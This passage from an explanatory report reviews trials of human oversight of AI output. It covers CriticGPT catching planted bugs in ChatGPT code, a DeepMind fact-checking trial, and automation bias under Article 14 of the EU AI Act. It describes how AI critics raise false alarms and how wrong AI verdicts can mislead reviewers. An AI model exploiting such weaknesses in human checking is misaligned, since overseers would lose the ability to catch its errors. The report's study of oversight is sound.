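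The researchers paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that they knew which errors a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other programmers did, although the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone.

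A drawback of CriticGPT was that it reported more trivial or imaginary bugs than people did. Programmers who used it deleted many of its comments, which left fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced alone but more than programmers produced without it. The researchers scored only the reviews, not any later decision to accept or reject the code, so the trial does not show how much good code people would reject because of false alarms.

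McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24 per cent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, second reviewers lowered the rating of "flawless" answers this much only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some criticisms may have persuaded reviewers without being right. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is mainly interesting for its method.

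#### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial at Google DeepMind that tested the parts of such help separately. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts of its work, and a tenth had no AI help.

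The researchers focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker had been unsure about. When its hidden verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people working alone. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent. The evidence therefore helped people when the verdict was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong.

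People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 86 per cent. When it was wrong, they did clearly worse than people working alone, even though Jain and colleagues had warned everyone who had help that the information could mislead them. Because every assisted group got the warning, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed them.

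The same researchers let the fact-checker decide alone whenever it was confident and sent only the 280 doubtful sentences to people. By itself, the fact-checker correctly judged 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences. When people decided the doubtful ones by majority vote, using the quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. This is one of the few cases in which people and a machine together did better than either alone.

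However, nobody looked at the sentences the fact-checker was confidently wrong about. The published rates imply there were about 125 of these, or three quarters of the remaining errors. An office that sent Dana only the doubtful letters would use her time well, but it would need another way to find mistakes in the rest.

The benefit of the quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, those working alone judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1. On the doubtful sentences, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An office that tests a checking aid on new staff should test it again once they know the job.

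A second model can also improve a draft before anyone checks it, as Röttger and colleagues' filter did.

### Awareness as a legal safeguard

According to Vicente and Matute, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's strengths and limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the system too much. High-risk systems are those used where mistakes could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

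This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028.

The trials give little reason to think that knowing an AI makes mistakes is enough to protect people from them. In the third Deusto warning experiment, more than 80 per cent of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the actual 17 per cent. But knowing the rate didn't tell them which answers were wrong, and they misjudged a third of the samples the AI mislabelled, compared with 4 per cent for people without it.

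None of these trials tested quite what Article 14 describes, because the warnings were about the machine's weaknesses and the law also refers to the overseer's. Telling Dana that people tend to approve well-written letters without checking the numbers might work better than telling her that the software can be wrong, because it points to something she could do differently. It might also fail for the same reason as other warnings if checking the numbers is still slow.

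Article 14 requires more than awareness, and a developer could meet its other requirements with measures that have better support from the trials, such as putting the relevant rule beside the deadline. But Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A regulator could ask developers to plant errors in a system's output and report how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. A developer who had only added a warning would then have to show that the warning worked.
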